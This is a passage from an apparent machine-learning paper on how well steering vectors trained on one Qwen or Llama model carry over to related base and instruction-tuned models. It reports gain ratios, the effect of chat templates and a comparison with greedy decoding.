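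The base model's vectors give Qwen2.5-Math-7B (23.4 − 14.3) / (42.8 − 14.3) = 0.32 of the gain it gets from its own vectors. The median over the 14 transfers is about a third. The best result is 0.94, from Qwen2.5-1.5B to its instruction-tuned version, and the worst is −0.34, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The worst result is a loss of only one point, but the ratio is large because the model's own vectors add only three.

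In all three groups, the base model's vectors achieved a larger share of the gain on the instruction-tuned model than the instruction-tuned model's vectors did on the base model. For Llama, the shares are 0.74 and 0.28, respectively.

The Llama result depends on the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each question. In the table, both Llama models used the same plain-text template. When the instruction-tuned model used a template with special chat markers, the gain disappeared: it scored 11.8% without vectors and 11.7% with the base model's vectors. Part of the original gain may therefore have come from compensating for an unsuitable template, under which the model scored only 3.3%.

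Some borrowed vectors also help less than greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Without any vectors, greedy decoding raises Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 21.5% with the chat markers and Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 24.8%, both above their scores with the base model's vectors. Borrowed vectors might still improve greedy decoding, but the transfer experiments used only random sampling.

Sinii and colleagues transferred only within one model family, and Wu and colleagues crossed families only for factual recall and other simple tasks. Neither group tested whether a soft prompt or prefix trained for multi-step reasoning on Llama would help Qwen. Vu and colleagues found that soft prompts trained on one task were useful starting points for training on another. A prompt translated from another model might be too, even if it works poorly at first, which would shorten the training on the new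 model but not replace it.
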